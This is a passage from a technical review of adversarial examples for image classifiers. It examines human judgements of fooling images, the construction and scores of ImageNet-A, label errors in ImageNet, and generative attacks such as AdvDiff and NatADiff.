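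If people see nothing in a fooling image, it has no class A for the network to confuse with B, so it can't belong to a confusing distribution. But Nguyen and colleagues' description left some doubt about whether people see nothing in these images.

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had named some pictures and asked them to guess its answers. They ran eight experiments, most with 200 people. One used 48 patterned fooling images and offered two labels for each, AlexNet's prediction and a label taken at random from the other images. People chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, and 98% of them did better than chance. When all 48 labels appeared at once, 88% of people still did better than chance.

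Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) replied, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, that people can match a network's labels more often than chance and still agree with it on few images. With 48 labels and 48 images, a person guessing at random matches the network on one image on average, so somebody who matched it on two counted as agreeing with it. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that blindfolded participants would show 45% agreement by this measure. The average person matched AlexNet on about five of the 48 images, and none of the 335 people in the two experiments of this kind matched it on half. A few images accounted for much of the agreement, including one that looks like a chainlink fence and that AlexNet labelled "chainlink fence".

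Dujmović and colleagues then picked alternative labels by eye to suit each image. For example, the network classified an image containing a glowing orange curve as a volcano. People were offered "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can show such a curve. Over ten images, 100 people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. Another 100 people, given random alternatives, chose it 49.8% of the time. Picking alternatives to suit the image makes low agreement more likely. But those alternatives were also among the network's 1,000 classes, and it still gave its chosen label more than 99% confidence.

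Zhou and Firestone found that people agreed with the network on eight pictures of static 29% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. But when Dujmović and colleagues made new static images by a standard method, people agreed with the network only at chance level, and agreement wasn't reliably above chance for any single image. They also tested 20 images on which ten networks mostly gave the same confident answer. Two networks picked at random agreed more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person choosing among lookalike labels agreed about 10% of the time.

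Part of the original finding still holds. When the alternatives are random, people pick the network's label more often than chance for most of the published images, because many share a colour or a shape with the class and a few plainly depict it. Nothing suggests that people think of the network's class unprompted, and Zhou and Firestone think it unlikely that people could easily find it without some idea of the options. They compare the images to a cloud that looks like a dog but doesn't appear to be one, a distinction that a classifier cannot express.

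### How the question changes the answer

These results are hard to compare directly because guessing succeeds more often when there are fewer options. A crude correction assumes that a person either knows the network's label or guesses evenly among the options. If a share k of people know it and guessing succeeds with probability c, the observed agreement a is

a = k + (1 − k)c, so k = (a − c) / (1 − c)

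Applied to the patterned fooling images, this gives:

| What people chose between | Guessing | Observed | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's label and a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 48% |
| The network's first and second choices | 50% | 61.6% | 23% |
| All 48 labels, guessing what a machine would say | 2.1% | 10.1% | 8% |
| All 48 labels, answering "What is this?" | 2.1% | 10.0% | 8% |
| The network's label and three random ones (ten images) | 25% | 49.8% | 33% |
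| The network's label and three lookalikes (ten images) | 25% | 28.5% | 5% |

The first four rows come from Zhou and Firestone's experiments and the last two from those of Dujmović and colleagues. People's agreement with the network depended heavily on the list of options, and hardly at all on whether they guessed a machine's answer or gave their own. By choosing the list, an experimenter could get 48% agreement from these images and argue that people "see" what a network sees, or get 5% and argue the opposite.

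Asking people to guess a machine's label instead of giving their own matters more for images that do have a human label. Zhou and Firestone showed people 100 perturbed digits and asked which digit, other than the original, the machine had classified each one as. Their answers matched the machine's label 16% of the time on average, against 11% by chance. People who could still read a 4 had to name another digit, so even a high score would not have shown that they no longer saw a 4.

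None of the experiments described so far offered a "cannot tell" button, and leaving it out can hide how many people were guessing. Suppose the only options are A and B, and 80% of answers are A. Perhaps 80% of people saw an A and the rest saw a B. It's equally possible that 60% saw an A, nobody saw a B, and the other 40% saw nothing they could identify and guessed, half of them choosing A and half B.

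Free naming, where people type what they see, avoids suggesting an answer, but it is laborious because someone has to match the replies to the network's classes. For example, ImageNet has a class for Chesapeake Bay retrievers, which most people would call dogs. Elsayed and colleagues merged such classes into broad ones before testing anyone, as did Gaziv and colleagues. A researcher using free naming would need to do the same.

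### Images that divide the judges

Some images may have no single human label. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, steered a diffusion model to draw digits that lie between two of a network's classes, or that two networks classify differently. They asked 400 people "What number is this image?", with the ten digits as options, and kept the answers of the 246 who passed attention checks. For close to 80% of the images, at least 80% of the answers were one of the two intended digits.

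Wei and colleagues also required each of the two digits to receive at least 10% of the answers before they counted an image as dividing people. But they had only 116,715 answers for 19,943 images, or about six per image. One answer in six is 17%, so a single careless click is enough to make an image count as divisive. The pattern over the whole collection is more reliable. After a network was trained on the human answers, its uncertainty about an image had a correlation of 0.74 with the spread of people's answers, which could not happen if the disagreements were only slips. Before that training the correlation was 0.08, so a standard network's uncertainty is almost no help in predicting which of these borderline digits people will disagree on.

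Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, varied the ambiguity in measured steps. They took the numerical codes that an image generator uses for the phrases "a duck" and "a rabbit" and mixed them in five proportions, with a share α of rabbit from 0.3 to 0.7. This gave 300 pictures. People had to call each one a duck or a rabbit, and Hu and colleagues fitted a curve to the answers:

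P(rabbit | α) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(α − m)))

Here m is the mixture at which half the answers are "rabbit", and β measures how abruptly the answers change around it. Hu and colleagues fitted the same curve to eight ImageNet classifiers, using their probabilities for the two animals. The classifiers switched to "rabbit" at a lower α than people did, and most switched more abruptly. The boundaries also differed for mixtures of elephant and rabbit, but by less.

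Most people call the mixtures between the two boundaries ducks, while classifiers tend to call them rabbits. These mixtures may not be a ready-made confusing distribution, because "most people" can mean 55%. According to the curve, 95% of people answer "duck" only when α is at least 2.94/β below m, where a classifier may well answer "duck" too. Some of these pictures are also deliberate hybrids, for which "both" would be a fair answer, but that option wasn't available. People's boundary was closer to α = 0.5, but this doesn't show that they were more accurate, because there is no correct point at which a duck becomes a rabbit and α = 0.5 is only the midpoint in the generator's text encoding.

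### What a convincing human check includes

One label per image is too few, even for ordinary photographs. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) compared three sets of labels from paid annotators with the official labels of CIFAR-10. Each set was between 81.9% and 82.8% correct, so a single annotator was wrong about once in six images. Thirteen networks trained on such labels scored between 84.5% and 90.0%. When a network and a single annotator disagree, the annotator may well be wrong.

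If six people look at an image and all call it A, the share of people who would do so could still be as low as 61%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Twenty unanimous answers raise this lower limit to 86%, and 59 raise it to 95%. A claim about a single image requires all 59 people to judge that image, but for a claim about a whole distribution, each person can judge a different image, provided the researcher draws the images at random and discards none afterwards.

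Judges should have as much time as they want and no information about the network's prediction. They should first name the image in their own words, because any list of options suggests answers. They can then choose from a list that includes A, B, a few classes resembling either, "something else" and "cannot tell". It is best to ask separately whether the image looks edited, after they have named it.

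Ordinary pictures of A and B, mixed in with the test images, show whether the judges know the classes and are paying attention. Gaziv and colleagues also included plain circles and triangles to estimate how often each judge pressed a button at random. Such checks can remove many judges (Wei and colleagues excluded 154 of their 400), so researchers must fix the exclusion rule in advance. Otherwise they could discard judges who happened to agree with the network. Useful controls include a flipped copy of the perturbation for perturbed images and an unsteered version for generated images.

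The results should give the full spread of answers for each image, because an average of 90% for A could mean that nine judges in ten chose A for every image, or that every judge chose A for nine images in ten and none did for the rest. "Cannot tell" must count as an answer other than A, because an image that half the judges can't identify has no reliable human label, even if the other half all choose A.

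## Photographs that people recognise and networks misclassify

ImageNet-A includes an unedited photograph of a dragonfly that ResNet-50 classified as a manhole cover with 99% confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues published the dataset, which contains 7,500 photographs of this kind. DenseNet-121 scored only about 2% on them, while such networks usually score 90% or more on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes.

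A drop of that size could mean that networks share a serious weakness, or that the 7,500 photographs are tiny, cluttered or wrongly labelled. Both explanations are partly true, so it matters how much of the drop each accounts for.

### How Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A

They first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that confusing any two would be an egregious error, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. Mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier would be easier to understand. They left out classes that overlap, such as "honeycomb" and "bee", classes that usually appear in the background, such as "valley", and classes whose appearance had changed since 2012, such as "iPod".

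The photographs came from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, and users' tags served as provisional labels. ImageNet's own test images would not have been enough, because the first round of filtering would have left some classes with no images.

Two ResNet-50 networks did that filtering. One was trained further on only the 200 classes, and the other kept its original training but could choose only among those 200. The test already described for dragonflies applied to every class. It removed 89% of the dragonfly pictures, so the networks had no difficulty with most of the dragonfly pictures people upload.

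Graduate students then spent several months checking the shortlist by eye. They had memorised the list of classes so that they could spot pictures containing two of them, the most common fault in such collections. They kept only a small part of the dragonfly shortlist, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that hundreds more pictures would have qualified with more time, so the low share doesn't measure how many labels were bad. The students checked carefully, but they could already see each picture's tag, and confirming a tag is easier than naming an unknown picture.

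### What the filter guarantees

The two networks used for filtering score 0% on ImageNet-A because the filter removed every image that either one classified correctly. Other networks won't necessarily score low. If their mistakes were unrelated to ResNet-50's, they would do about as well on ImageNet-A as on the unfiltered downloads.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, and it classified 2.17% of these photographs correctly. AlexNet, a much older design, got 1.77% right, and VGG16 got 2.63%. Random guessing among the 200 classes would get 0.5%. To test whether different earlier training would lead to different mistakes, they also trained a ResNet-50 to recognise scenes, such as kitchens and harbours, before training it on ImageNet. It scored 1.56%.

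They then trained a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A, and it still got fewer than 2% of the remaining photographs right. This is weak evidence that ImageNet-A meets the most demanding condition set out earlier, that a distribution should go on fooling a network after retraining. The network had only 6,000 photographs to learn from, or about 30 per class. Hendrycks and colleagues had also deliberately limited how often any one confusion could appear, so there were few repeated patterns to learn.

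Errors can vary widely across pictures of the same animal. One swimming alligator was classified as a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel, depending on the frame.

So networks of that period failed on the same photographs, though not necessarily in the same way. The early results could not show why. Every network would also fail on a blurred speck with the wrong label, and if ImageNet-A consisted mostly of such images, no later network could do well on it either.

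### How the scores have risen

Later networks do much better. The table gives the share of ImageNet-A that each one classifies correctly. The first seven figures come from Hendrycks and colleagues, and the last two from *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*.

| Network | Correct on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152 (a deeper version) | 6.1% |
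| ResNet-50, best of the altered-image training methods | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on a tenfold larger collection | 11.4% |
| Res2Net-152 (a revised design) | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base (a transformer) | 28.2% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7, trained partly on perturbed images | 44.7% |

Each network in the table was trained on at most about 14 million labelled images. Networks trained on larger external datasets scored much higher, and *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* cites a score of 83.7% for a bigger EfficientNet trained this way.

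The next improvement came from vision-language models, which learn from images and the text that accompanied them on the web. To classify a photograph, the model compares it with a phrase for each class ("a photo of a dragonfly") and picks the closest match, without training on the list of classes. Google's CoCa (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) scored 90.2% on ImageNet-A by this method, and Meta's Perception Encoder (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 92.6%, among the highest published results.

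These scores show that most of the labels are right and most of the objects visible, since a model could not otherwise match nine labels in ten. The photographs therefore contained the information needed to classify them, and the networks of 2019 failed to use it. However, ImageNet-A came from public photo sites, and training collections scraped from the web may well include pictures from the same sites, or even the same pictures. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* raised this worry in 2021, and training collections have grown a great deal since.

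Not all recent models score highly. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, audited 22 vision-language models, most of them variants of CLIP (OpenAI's model of 2021), SigLIP 2 (a later Google model) and BLIP-2. They tested how well the models classified images, outlined objects and answered questions about pictures. SigLIP 2 was the most robust family overall. The lowest ImageNet-A score they single out is 34.17%, from "robust CLIP", a version with additional training against small perturbations. Ordinary CLIP did better on ImageNet-A, but the two were comparable on ImageNet itself, so testing on ImageNet alone would not have revealed the difference.

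Jia and colleagues also looked for the source of the remaining errors. They made heat maps of the parts of each picture that most affected the prediction. In cluttered scenes, the maps for CLIP and BLIP-2 were spread over the whole picture, while those for SigLIP 2 stayed closer to the object. The researchers then switched off CLIP's attention heads (parallel units that combine information from different parts of the image) one at a time. Single heads mattered a great deal for some kinds of misleading image, but for ImageNet-A they found no consistent pattern. The remaining errors don't seem to have a common cause that could be found and removed.

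### Where the human figure of 90% comes from

Jia and colleagues describe the photographs in ImageNet-A as easy for people and put human accuracy at about 90%, but give no source beside the figure. The figure appears to come from one sentence in the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, who estimate that their graduate students would get approximately 90% right. They do not say how many students took part, how many photographs they saw, or whether any of them had helped to choose the pictures. The estimate is a reasonable guess by people who knew the collection well, not a measurement, so a model that scores 92.6% has not been shown to do better than people.

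A small experiment in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* tested how well people recognise photographs from ImageNet-A. Four adults studied 600 training photographs, three for each of the 200 classes, and then took a qualifying test on 200 ordinary ImageNet pictures. Two of them reached the 90% pass mark. These two each classified 600 ImageNet-A photographs with much of the background cut away, and got 79.5% and 76.7% right. The best network in the study got 49.6% right on the full set from which those photographs were drawn.

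Those photographs were not a representative sample of ImageNet-A. Cropping makes an object easier to recognise, but the experiment used only pictures that ResNet-50 still misclassified after cropping, which makes the sample harder. It also tested only two people. Even so, the result suggests that 90% is somewhat high for anyone who hasn't spent months working with the class list.

The two people often missed different photographs. Both were right on 384 of the 600, exactly one was right on 169, and both were wrong on 47, so at least one of them recognised 92% of the photographs. Many of each person's errors may have come from not knowing the categories, since not everybody can tell a leafhopper from a weevil, however clear the picture. The 47 that both missed are more doubtful as natural adversarial examples, because two trained people failed to give the human label. Networks also did worse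 on the photographs that the two people found harder.

Asking people to choose among 200 technical classes is stricter than this question requires. Someone who calls a leafhopper "some sort of beetle" fails the test, but would never call it a manhole cover. The experiment measured whether people find the exact class, and nobody seems to have measured how often they would accept the class the network chose.

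### Cropping to the object

Stingrays in ImageNet's training photographs are mostly in water, but some in ImageNet-A lie on the shore. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* describes a stingray that one network classified as a volcano with a probability of 88%, a snake on stony ground misclassified as a "stone wall", and a lynx on a wooden bridge misclassified as a "park bench". For 100 photographs chosen at random, the study mapped the areas that had most influenced the network. In about 70% of the misclassified photographs, those areas did not overlap the object.

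Heat maps are open to interpretation, so ten volunteers tested the idea directly by cutting each photograph down to a rectangle around the object. Accuracy rose for every network:

| Network | Whole photograph | Cropped |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 34.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7, trained partly on perturbed images | 44.7% | 59.6% |

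ResNet-50's gain does not by itself show that cropping helps. The filter kept only pictures that ResNet-50 misclassified, so the network's score started at zero and almost any change to the pictures, helpful or not, would have raised it. The filter did not use ResNeXt-101, and that network still gained 29 points, so the benefit of cropping is real.

Cropping removes the background, but it also enlarges the object, because the program stretches every crop to the size that the network expects. To separate the two effects, the study sorted the crops by size and gave ResNet-50 smaller inputs for the smaller crops, so that each object stayed at roughly its original scale. Accuracy was then 16.9%. By this estimate, about two thirds of the gain came from removing the background and the rest from enlarging the object. The experiment used only ResNet-50, so some of the 16.9% may be the rebound that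 any change to the images would have produced.

Magnification helped most with small objects. For 868 photographs in which the object spanned a sixteenth to an eighth of the picture, doubling the input size raised accuracy from 7.6% to 27.5%. An object that small spans at most 28 pixels of a 224-pixel image, and people would also struggle to recognise it if they saw only those pixels.

A person who draws a rectangle around the dragonfly has already located it for the network. Accuracy also improves when a program finds the objects itself. An object detector proposes regions that may contain something and classifies each one. A detector built on ResNeXt-101 got 22.3% of ImageNet-A right, while the same network given the whole picture at the same resolution got 7.4%.

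Cropping recovers much of the accuracy, but the best of these networks still misclassifies four in ten photographs. Some of the remaining failures involve odd shapes or something in front of the object, such as a monarch butterfly behind gauze that ResNet-50 classified as an acorn. Explaining why networks rely on backgrounds and surface patterns requires experiments that vary these cues one at a time.

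### Photographs chosen by a rule

ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. To measure how often networks fail on unusual photographs, researchers have to choose the photographs without using a network's predictions.

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built the *ObjectNet* dataset by asking contributors to photograph household objects at home, telling them which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. The dataset contains 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which match ImageNet classes. They did not discard photographs that networks classified correctly. Networks' accuracy on the matching classes was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet.

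That is a large drop for instructions as ordinary as "lay the chair on its side", and it is about half the drop on ImageNet-A. The comparison is rough because the classes and photographs differ, but it suggests how much selection adds to the drop. ObjectNet isn't a confusing distribution either, since its errors do not all fall on one class. Networks now do much better on both datasets, and the Perception Encoder scores 88.2% on ObjectNet.

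Each label in ObjectNet comes from the person who held the object, so outright mistakes are unlikely. A stranger may still be unable to recognise the object from the picture. For example, a viewer may need a moment or a hint to recognise a frying pan seen edge-on.

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2019) tested viewpoint further by rendering three-dimensional computer models of familiar objects from many angles and positions, instead of using photographs. Inception v3 readily recognised the objects in their usual poses but misclassified 97% of poses across the whole range. The failures carried over to other networks. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception v3 had misclassified, ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%, and an object detector trained on a different dataset misclassified 75.5%.

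These numbers are startling partly because the range of poses is so wide. Nobody has ever seen a bus in most of the orientations it could take in empty space. Some poses put the camera underneath the bus or very close to one panel, and a person might not recognise those either. The transfer figures also count any error by the second network, even when it chose a different wrong class from the first. Even so, a modest turn away from the usual pose was often enough to change the prediction, much as Engstrom and colleagues found for rotations of a flat image.

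Perhaps the most interesting rule for producing a distribution of confusing photographs is the crudest one, sticking a misleading label on the object. The audit by Jia and colleagues includes RTA-100, a collection of 1,000 photographs of objects from 100 categories, each with a misleading printed or handwritten word physically attached. Robust CLIP classified 31.6% of them correctly. In pictures with misleading text, CLIP's heat maps shifted from the object to the lettering, and switching off certain attention heads changed accuracy by more than 15 points.

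A photographer can follow the instruction "put a sticker that reads *dog* on a cat", which names the expected wrong class in advance. People would presumably still say the animal is a cat. Such photographs come closer to a confusing distribution than anything in ImageNet-A. But Jia and colleagues report how often the models missed the object, not how often they chose the written word, so the errors may be less uniform than the explanation suggests. The method also depends on a model that has learned to connect pictures with text, and would do little to a classifier such as ResNet-50.

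### When the label is wrong

All these accuracies assume that the official label is right. In ImageNet, which researchers used to train most of the networks and use to test them, the label is often wrong. It usually came from the search query that retrieved the photograph, so a picture found under "pier" was labelled "pier" even if it shows a suspension bridge.

Researchers have relabelled ImageNet several times. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, had several people judge each photograph in a sample. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, covered all 50,000 validation images and counted a prediction as correct if it matched any label people had accepted for the picture. They found objects from more than one class in between 15% and 21% of the images.

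The latest estimate is much higher. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators recheck the validation set. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. They also found that 33.3% of the images showed objects from several classes and 3.8% contained nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Some corrections required outside research. Volkov and colleagues changed a "Saharan horned viper" to a sidewinder, a near-identical American snake, after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

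If the labels are this poor, some of a network's apparent errors must be correct answers. A companion study lets one work out how many. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled 31,250 images from 625 classes and tested 13 models against both sets of labels. For each model they give its accuracy on the original labels (O), its accuracy on the new ones (R) and the share of images on which it was right by both (B). The images it got wrong by the old labels make up 1 − O of the total, and those that it got wrong by the old labels but right by the new ones make up R − B. The share of apparent errors that the new labels accept is therefore

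(R − B) / (1 − O)

| Model | O | R | B | Apparent errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 (a large classifier trained on ImageNet) | 90.1% | 90.0% | 84.4% | 57% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.2% | 88.9% | 82.7% | 53% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 84.1% | 87.1% | 79.6% | 47% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI's chat model of 2024) | 76.4% | 82.4% | 72.8% | 41% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 37.1% | 47.9% | 35.8% | 19% |

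The better the model, the larger the share of its apparent errors that are acceptable answers. For EVA-02, the share is more than half. Stronger models make fewer real mistakes, so bad labels account for more of their apparent errors.

These percentages make the models look somewhat better than they are. Kisel and colleagues count every answer as correct when a picture contains none of the 1,000 classes, and such pictures make up 4.3% of their images. A good part of the accepted errors may therefore come from images that have no correct label. The annotators also saw model predictions beside each image, which helped them notice small objects but may have made them more likely to agree with the models.

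Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, found a similar figure with a different method. They reviewed by hand every mistake that a few of the best models of the time still made on ImageNet when scored with labels that allowed several answers per image. Nearly half of these answers were in fact correct. About 40% were obviously wrong to the reviewers, who collected 68 of the clearest cases as a test for future models.

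Bad labels also cause some of a network's wrong answers to be counted as right. EVA-02's accuracy is nearly the same under both sets of labels because about 5.7% of the images switch from wrong to right and about 5.8% switch from right to wrong. In the second group, the network had given the original label, which the annotators rejected. Where the annotators found a single object and disagreed with the original label, EVA-02 matched them on only 27% of images. InternVL3.5, a chat model that scores far lower overall, matched them on 39%. Networks trained on ImageNet seem to learn the habits of its labellers along with the classes. Errors that several such networks share may therefore come from their training labels rather than from how networks see.

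ImageNet-A should suffer less from this because its 200 classes are far apart, it excludes the worst overlaps, and students checked every picture. But Volkov and colleagues count it among the collections that inherit ImageNet's problems, and the volunteers who cropped its 7,500 photographs removed 127 (1.7%) as unsuitable. One showed a pug next to a Rottweiler, and both breeds are ImageNet-A classes. Another was labelled "ambulance" but contained no ambulance, and a third was labelled "cucumber" but showed a person wearing eyeshades that looked like cucumber slices.

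The 1.7% error rate in ImageNet-A's labels is small compared with the 98% of photographs that DenseNet-121 got wrong. It matters more now that the Perception Encoder misses only 7.4%. If it misses all 127 mislabelled photographs, they account for nearly a quarter of its errors. The true rate of label errors could be higher than 1.7%, because the volunteers knew each label in advance and removed only pictures in which they could not find the object or found too many.

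## Images generated from scratch to mislead a network

Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 pictures to find their 80 dragonflies. An attacker can avoid such a search by using a generative model, a network that learns from a collection of images to produce new ones like them. The attacker can generate as many pictures as they want and adjust the model's input until a classifier makes a mistake. Such a picture has no original whose label could be copied. The attacker knows which class they requested, but the model may have produced something else, and only people can check what the picture shows.

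### Searching a generator's input

Song and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, which trains two networks against each other. The generator, g, turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to make this harder. In the version they chose, the generator also takes a class as input, so that g(z, A) should be an image of class A. An auxiliary classifier, c, helps train the generator to produce images of the requested class. With the class fixed at "4", different values of z give differently written fours.

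The attack leaves the generator's weights alone and adjusts only z. It starts from a random list z⁰ and looks for a z that minimises

L = −log f(B | g(z, A)) + λ₁ · mean(max(|z_i − z⁰_i| − ε, 0)) − λ₂ · log c(A | g(z, A))

Here f(B | x) is the probability that the target classifier gives to a wrong class B, so the f term falls as the classifier becomes more confident of B. The λ₁ term penalises every entry of z that moves more than ε from its starting value. Without it, the search might keep arriving at the same image. The c term keeps the image recognisable as A, at least to the auxiliary classifier.

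Song and colleagues explain the search's success with the same linear argument that explains the panda example. If the classifier's score is roughly linear in z, small changes to many entries of z add up, just as small changes to many pixels do. But a good generator turns the changed z into another plausible 4 rather than a 4 with a haze over it.

Five paid workers then labelled each image with one of the classes, or with "N/A" if the image looked wrong or fitted no class. The majority vote became the human label. On ordinary MNIST digits, it matched the official label 99.6% of the time.

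### What the success rates count

The first targets were two MNIST networks with certified defences. This kind of training yields a mathematical proof that no perturbation within some bound can change how the network classifies a given image. For an ε of 0.1, the proofs capped the success rate of any perturbation attack at 35.0% on one network and 5.8% on the other. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images per digit against each network and report success rates of 86.6% and 88.8%. The proofs are still valid because they cover small changes to existing images, and the generated images are new.

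The target network misclassified all of these images, because Song and colleagues searched for ones it got wrong. The success rate is therefore the share in which the workers saw the requested digit. It was above 80% for most digits, but only 48.3% and 57.3% for the digit 1. Perhaps few distortions of a single stroke mislead a network without also misleading people.

They also attacked adversarially trained networks, this time choosing the wrong class in advance and making 100 images for each pair of classes. In some runs they let the attack add a little computed noise to the generated image.

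| Network with adversarial training | Projected gradient descent | Generated | Generated, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN (photographed digits) | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA (faces, classified as male or female) | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The columns measure different things. The figures for projected gradient descent give the share of attempts that misled the network. The others give the share of misleading images that people accepted, which does not show how hard it was to find a misleading image.

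For a given pair of digits, A and B, the generated images come fairly close to the working definition of a confusing distribution. The network classifies all of them as B, and people classify about 85% of them as A. But the search queries the network on every image, so this is the weak version of a confusing distribution, which exists for any imperfect network.

The digits transferred poorly to other networks. Song and colleagues took the digits they had made against the adversarially trained MNIST network, kept those that the workers accepted, and tested them on other networks. A network of the same design without adversarial training classified 95.1% of them correctly, against 99.5% for ordinary digits. Two networks of a different design got 92.7% and 93.7% right, and the two certified networks did worse, at 77.1% and 84.3%. With the added noise, accuracy fell to 78.3% on the network of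 the same design and to 63.0% on one of the certified networks. Much of the transfer therefore came from the noise, which is an ordinary perturbation, while the digits themselves mostly exploited weaknesses of the network they were made against.

People could usually tell the generated digits from real ones. When they saw a generated digit beside one from MNIST and had to pick the synthetic one, they were right 76.8% of the time for one certified network and 78.2% for the other, where guessing gives 50%. Perturbed digits were easier to spot. When Song and colleagues raised ε in projected gradient descent until it misled the certified networks about as often as the generated digits did, people identified the altered digit 92.9% and 87.6% of the time.

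### Diffusion models and how to steer them

Most recent attacks of this kind use diffusion models, which can produce convincing pictures of almost anything. To train one, a program takes a photograph x₀ and mixes it with random noise n:

x_t = α(t)·x₀ + β(t)·n

As t increases, the photograph fades and the noise grows, until hardly anything else is left. A network, written ε_θ, learns to estimate the noise in x_t. Subtracting that estimate gives a guess at the clean picture:

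x̂₀ = (x_t − β(t)·ε_θ(x_t, t)) / α(t)

A single estimate of this kind is poor when it starts from pure noise, so the program removes only a little of the noise, estimates again, and repeats. Collins and colleagues used 200 such steps with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public model that works on a compressed code and decodes it into pixels at the end.

The network can also take a text prompt, such as the name of class A. At each step the program runs it with the prompt and without, and takes the difference:

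v_A = ε_θ(x_t, t, A) − ε_θ(x_t, t)

It then uses ε_θ(x_t, t) + ω·v_A as its noise estimate. Setting ω above 1 (Collins and colleagues use 7.5) exaggerates the prompt's effect, so the picture follows the prompt more closely. The process so far uses no classifier.

The AdvDiff attack (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2024) combines the prompt for A with the steering term introduced earlier, s·∇log p(B | x_t), which pushes the classifier's answer towards B.

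Such steering may add only an ordinary perturbation, partly because of how the classifier was trained. Researchers originally designed gradient steering for classifiers trained on noisy images. Noise hides faint patterns, so these classifiers have to rely on larger features, and their gradients tend to add features that people can see. A standard ImageNet classifier has not been trained this way and responds strongly to faint patterns, as the panda example showed, so adding one is enough to produce the intended classification.

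The timing of the gradient probably matters too. When Collins and colleagues ran AdvDiff's method, they applied the gradient only near the end of generation, when a picture's layout is largely settled and mostly fine detail can still change. The gradient could therefore add little more than a faint pattern.

### How NatADiff puts the wrong class into the picture

NatADiff, a method by Collins and colleagues, is based on the observation that misclassified photographs often contain something associated with the wrong class. It is designed to generate similar pictures, which people still recognise as the correct class but which contain visible traces of the wrong one.

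One change is to the classifier's gradient. The program gives the classifier the current guess at the clean picture, x̂₀, because a standard classifier copes badly with noise. It also makes several transformed copies T_i(x̂₀), averages the classifier's scores h over them, and takes the gradient of the result:

g = ∇ log σ_B( average over i of h(T_i(x̂₀)) )

Here σ_B converts the averaged scores into a probability for B. Cropping or rotating the picture disturbs a faint pattern, which depends on exact alignment with the pixels, but a banana is still recognizable after cropping. Averaging therefore weakens the pull towards faint patterns more than the pull towards visible features. The program divides g by its length so that s alone sets the strength of the push.

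The other main change is a prompt that names both classes, for instance "banana and burger" for a burger that should be classified as a banana. With v_AB for the direction that this prompt gives, the noise estimate becomes

ε_θ(x_t, t) + (1 − μ)·ω·v_A + μ·ρ·v_AB

Collins and colleagues set ω and ρ to 7.5 and μ to 0.2, so four fifths of the guidance comes from the prompt for A and one fifth from the prompt for both. This part of the method uses no classifier, so it is not tuned to a particular network's weaknesses.

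Both kinds of steering can spoil a picture. To let the diffusion model repair the damage, the program adds noise back and repeats each step five times during part of the process. If the finished picture does not mislead the surrogate (the network that supplies the gradient), the program starts again with a stronger push, for up to five attempts. One picture takes about 103 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for projected gradient descent.

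The method has two versions. The "targeted" version picks B at random. The "untargeted" version also has a target, but it picks the class whose name is closest in meaning to A, according to CLIP's text encoder.

### The results on ImageNet

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the untargeted images misled nine networks 68.2% of the time on average, compared with 17.6% for projected gradient descent and 5.7% for unaltered photographs. Collins and colleagues count any answer other than the requested class as a success.

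These averages include ResNet-50 itself, which projected gradient descent and NatADiff both misled almost every time. The table lists ResNet-50 separately from the other eight networks, and the last two columns give the rate on ResNet-50 after two treatments that remove faint patterns. One averages the network's predictions over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of the picture. The other, DiffPure, adds noise to the picture, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise.

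| Images | ResNet-50 | Other eight | ResNet-50, averaged copies | ResNet-50, DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3% | 5.7% | – | – |
| Photographs with projected gradient descent | 99.4% | 7.3% | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| AdvDiff's method, random B | 99.6% | 31.4% | 35.2% | 35.0% |
| AdvDiff's method, similar B | 99.9% | 38.9% | 65.8% | 42.4% |
| NatADiff, random B | 96.9% | 51.8% | 85.7% | 56.3% |
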